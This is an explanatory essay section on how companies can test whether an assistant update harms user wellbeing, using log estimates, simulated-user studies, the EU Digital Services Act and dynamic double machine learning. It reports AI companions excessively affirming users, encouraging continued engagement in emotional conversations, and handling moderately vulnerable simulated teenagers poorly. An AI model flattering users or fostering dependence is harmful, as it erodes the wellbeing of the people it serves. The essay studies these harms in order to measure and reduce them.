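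The two kinds of evidence would work better together. Suppose a company estimates from its logs that one extra unit of affirmation, sustained for eight weeks, lowers wellbeing by 0.49 points, as in the reliance example, and an offline test shows that the candidate is 0.3 units more affirming than the current version. The predicted loss is about 0.15 points, above the threshold of 0.10. Expert testers could then argue about whether 0.3 is the right score, which is easier to settle than whether a model feels off.

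OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems based on proxy measurements or qualitative signals, even when A/B tests look good. This makes sense for a company that launches a few major updates a year, because it can tolerate some false alarms.

### Simulated users

A company can also test a candidate on simulated people, which requires no logs and exposes nobody to harm. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulated children, teenagers and young adults talking to an AI companion for 30 days. They tested six models on 24 kinds of risk at three levels of vulnerability, a total of 12,960 simulated days.

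Each simulated user has a set of psychological variables, such as separation anxiety, with values between 0 and 1. A language model turns these values into an inner monologue, and another plays the user in up to seven exchanges a day. At the end of each day, a third model updates each variable by at most 0.2 and helps choose what happens next. A separate judge scores the companion's behaviour from 0 to 4, where 4 is safest. On 100 episodes, its scores agreed well with those of three experts (weighted kappa 0.79).

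Shen and colleagues found that by day 30, about 47% of trials had a running average score at or above the first day's score. This is weak evidence that the companions' behaviour got worse, though the paper's conclusion that short tests overstate safety rests mainly on it. When scores vary at random around a constant level, the first day's score is above that level about half the time, and in those trials the running average will usually end up below the first day's score.

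Their comparison between users is more useful. When simulated teenagers tested the boundaries of intimacy with a companion, all six models did worse with moderately vulnerable users than with either highly vulnerable or less vulnerable ones. Shen and colleagues suggest that obvious distress triggers safeguards that subtler signs don't. A company could check its own safeguard for the same weakness.

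Simulations can examine situations missing from the logs, including replies the old version never gave, but the simulator's designers decide how users respond to those replies. In the reliance example, the true effect of eight affirming weeks is −0.49. If a simulator assumed that 50% of reliance carries over each week instead of 80%, it would give −0.20. If its designers hadn't thought of reliance, it would give +0.10. *Autonomous Information Seeking* (2026), a review of recommender systems, warns that small errors in simulated responses can compound into misleading conclusions about long-term welfare.

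Developers of these tools are fairly cautious about them. *SimAI* (2026) used 42 simulated users to test how three models respond to people at risk of psychosis. The failures resembled those that psychologists had found by playing such users themselves, but the paper leaves open whether the findings carry over to real conversations. *PsyBer-Agent* (2026), which presents a simulator for recommenders, advises against basing a launch on the simulator's results alone.

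MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes tests of ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations. In emotional conversations, the models avoided encouraging the user to keep talking only 1.7% of the time. Experts rated about 81% of sampled conversations as realistic, but MIT Media Lab says the scores don't directly measure effects on users. Such tests are a good way to find out how a candidate policy behaves under pressure, but the company still needs data from real people to estimate how that behaviour affects them.

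### Legal duties and current practice

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires very large online platforms and search engines to assess systemic risks from their services, including their algorithmic systems. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying functionalities "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. According to the DSA Observatory's *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA* (2026), these include risks to users' physical and mental wellbeing, and companies must take appropriate, effective and proportionate steps to reduce them.

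The duty clearly covers the recommender of a very large platform, but it covers an assistant only if the assistant belongs to such a service or counts as one itself. It is unclear whether a more affirming tone would count as a functionality with a critical impact. The provision on risk assessment sets no numerical threshold for harm and prescribes no statistical method, so a company could use an estimate from logs in its assessment but doesn't have to.

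A search of preprints found no published use of dynamic DML on wellbeing logs from an assistant or a recommender. The search was narrow, and companies may use the method without publishing the results. In a related application, *Evaluating (weighted) dynamic treatment effects by double machine learning* (Bodory, Huber and Lafférs, 2020) compares sequences of training in Job Corps, an American programme for young people. Researchers who study the wellbeing of chatbot users have relied on surveys and randomised trials instead. Zhang and colleagues, for example, surveyed Character.AI users and found consistent results when they repeated their analysis on the 331 people who were still using chatbots a year later.
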